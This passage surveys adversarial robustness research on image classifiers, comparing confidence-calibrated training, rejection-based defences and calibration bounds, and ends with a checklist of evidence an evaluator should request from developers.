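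target = λ × (100% for the right class) + (1 − λ) × (an equal share for every class)

λ = (1 − size of the change / ε)^10

ε is the largest change used in training. With ten classes, the target probability for the right class is 100 per cent for an unchanged image, 41 per cent for a change of a tenth of ε and almost exactly 10 per cent for a change of half of ε. The hope is that the network will also give low confidence for changes larger than ε and for other kinds of attack.

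The researchers set the threshold so that it accepts 99 per cent of the clean pictures the network labels correctly. They then ran seven kinds of attack, most of them designed to maximise confidence, and kept the worst result for each picture. The table gives the error rates among accepted pictures. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Data and attack | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
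|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L-infinity 0.03 (as in training) | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, L-infinity 0.06 | 100% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN, L2 of 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.03 (as in training) | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

The calibrated networks did much better than the adversarially trained ones against L2 attacks, which neither method had used in training. Results were mixed against the attack that was used in training. On CIFAR-10, the calibrated network mislabelled 10.1 per cent of clean pictures, compared with 16.6 per cent for the adversarially trained network.

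Later tests were less favourable. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, designed stronger attacks and also considered the problems refusals can cause. If a self-driving car's classifier refuses a slightly altered speed-limit sign, the car may need a human to intervene. They therefore counted failures in two ways. Both counts include pictures accepted with the wrong label and clean pictures refused. The stricter count also includes refusals of pictures changed by less than 5 per cent of the budget, which is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, 5 per cent is less than half a grey level.

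| Method, CIFAR-10 | Failures if refusing any altered picture is free | Failures if refusing a tiny change counts |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 72.3% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, refusing pictures close to a boundary | 43.3% | 43.3% |

The 100 per cent figure follows from the design. The threshold on SVHN was about 60 per cent, and the training target falls below 60 per cent once the change exceeds about 6 per cent of ε. A network that learned its targets perfectly would therefore refuse attacked pictures that a person couldn't tell from the originals. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues could make the calibrated network refuse 99.3 per cent of test digits by making changes of 0.02 or less. The method's one remaining advantage there was against changes larger than those in training, where its failure rate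 was 24.5 per cent when refusals didn't count as failures, compared with 100 per cent for ordinary adversarial training with a threshold.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) also criticises confidence thresholds, because training adjusts the probability of the right class while the threshold uses the highest probability of any class. That highest probability may not be calibrated when the predicted label is wrong. The paper trains a separate score for deciding which images to reject instead. In tests by Chen and colleagues, this method's failure rate on CIFAR-10 was 51.2 per cent, no better than that of a plain confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network.

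Chen and colleagues' own method, the last in the table, uses distance instead of confidence. It runs a short attack on each picture and refuses the picture if the label changes within about 1.4 grey levels. If every clean picture were at least 0.75ε from the boundary and the system refused anything within 0.25ε of it, a change of less than 0.5ε would leave the picture outside the refusal zone, with the right label. A change of ε could carry the picture at most 0.25ε past the boundary, where the system would refuse it. Real pictures are often closer to the boundary than 0.75ε, which helps explain why the method still fails on 43.3 per cent of them.

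### Attacks that change the confidence and keep the label

An attacker may not need to cause a wrong label. Lowering the confidence of correctly labelled images would make a system with a threshold refuse them or overwhelm its reviewers with harmless cases.

A confidence threshold can perform badly on two photographs in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*. Both were altered by the same amount, but the network labelled one correctly at 2.3 per cent confidence and the other wrongly at 76 per cent. A threshold of 50 per cent would therefore reject the right answer and accept the wrong one. The paper uses low-confidence pictures like the first in training, to make the network less underconfident under tiny changes.

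Graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items, face the same problem. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes attacks that shift these networks' confidence without changing the label, so tests that count only changed labels would miss them. The attacker has to be careful, because even minimal gradient-based changes often alter the label.

### Bounds on how far confidence can move

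Most certificates of robustness guarantee the label and leave the confidence free to move. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to bound the calibration error of medical image classifiers under small attacks. They sort pictures into bins by confidence and add three terms for each bin:

bound = calibration error on clean pictures + √(ln(2/0.05) / (2m)) + L × R

Here m is the number of pictures in the bin, R is the largest L2 change, and L is the steepest gradient of the confidence among those pictures. The middle term allows for chance variation in a small sample. With a clean error of 5 percentage points, 200 pictures, L = 0.5 and R = 0.1, the bound is 5 + 9.6 + 5, or 19.6 points.

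On eight medical image datasets, the bound held for 90 to 99 per cent of bins under five kinds of perturbation with R = 0.1. It held less often on three datasets whose test images differed from those used to set the bound, where it held for only 23 to 57 per cent of bins for a ResNet-18.

These bounds aren't a strict guarantee, because they can fail even on pictures that meet their assumptions. The gradient at a picture doesn't limit how steep the confidence becomes nearby, and the allowance for chance doesn't cover a systematic fall in accuracy when an attack changes labels. The bounds are also loose, differing from the measured calibration error by an average of 32 to 50 percentage points for the two smaller vision transformers. Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step, which seems right. Even a tight bound of this kind would describe only the average of a bin, which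 isn't enough for an operator deciding about one picture.

### Fragile pictures and attacked pictures

In a margin-consistent robust model, a small logit margin is a good sign that a clean image would be easy to attack. Ngnawé and colleagues also estimated such a model's overall robust accuracy by attacking only a small part of the test set.

Kalita and Singh use the same margin to derive a guarantee about accidental disturbances. For a label to change, the top logit and the one that overtakes it must together move by at least the margin. If they move by a and b, then a + b is at most √2 × √(a² + b²), so the label can change only if the margin is at most √2 times the L2 length of the change in all the logits. An operator can apply the six mild changes to 999 unlabelled pictures, calculate the largest value of this bound for each picture, and use the 950th smallest of those values as a threshold.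 The chance that a new picture has a margin above the threshold and still changes label under one of the six is then at most 5 per cent. The guarantee held in all 84 runs, but it covers only those six changes on pictures from the same source, and does not extend to deliberate attacks.

On a suitable robust model, a large margin is no evidence that a picture is unaltered, because the margin describes the picture as received. If someone has already moved a photograph of a dog well inside the "teapot" region, its margin is large. A test for fragile pictures would correctly rate it as sturdy, because further small changes would leave the label at "teapot". A small margin on such a model is still a good reason to review a picture.

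### What an evaluator should ask to see

Someone assessing a system that refuses low-confidence pictures should ask its developer for:

- The exact threshold and temperature, the false-alarm rate on clean pictures from the place of use, and an estimate of how common attacks are there. These give the number of wrong flags per day.
- An attack that knows about the threshold and aims for high confidence in a wrong class, repeated many times on each picture, with the worst result counted. The best single run against the calibrated SVHN network gave an error rate of 23.6 per cent, while 84 runs together gave 39.1.
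- Results for several sizes of change, including some larger than those used in training, and for more than one norm.
- The smallest change that makes the system refuse a picture it would otherwise label correctly, and an account of what happens after a refusal.
- A comparison between the claimed robust accuracy with detection and the best known classifier at half the distance.
- If the system uses the logit margin to find fragile pictures, the rank correlation between that margin and measured distances for the model actually in use.
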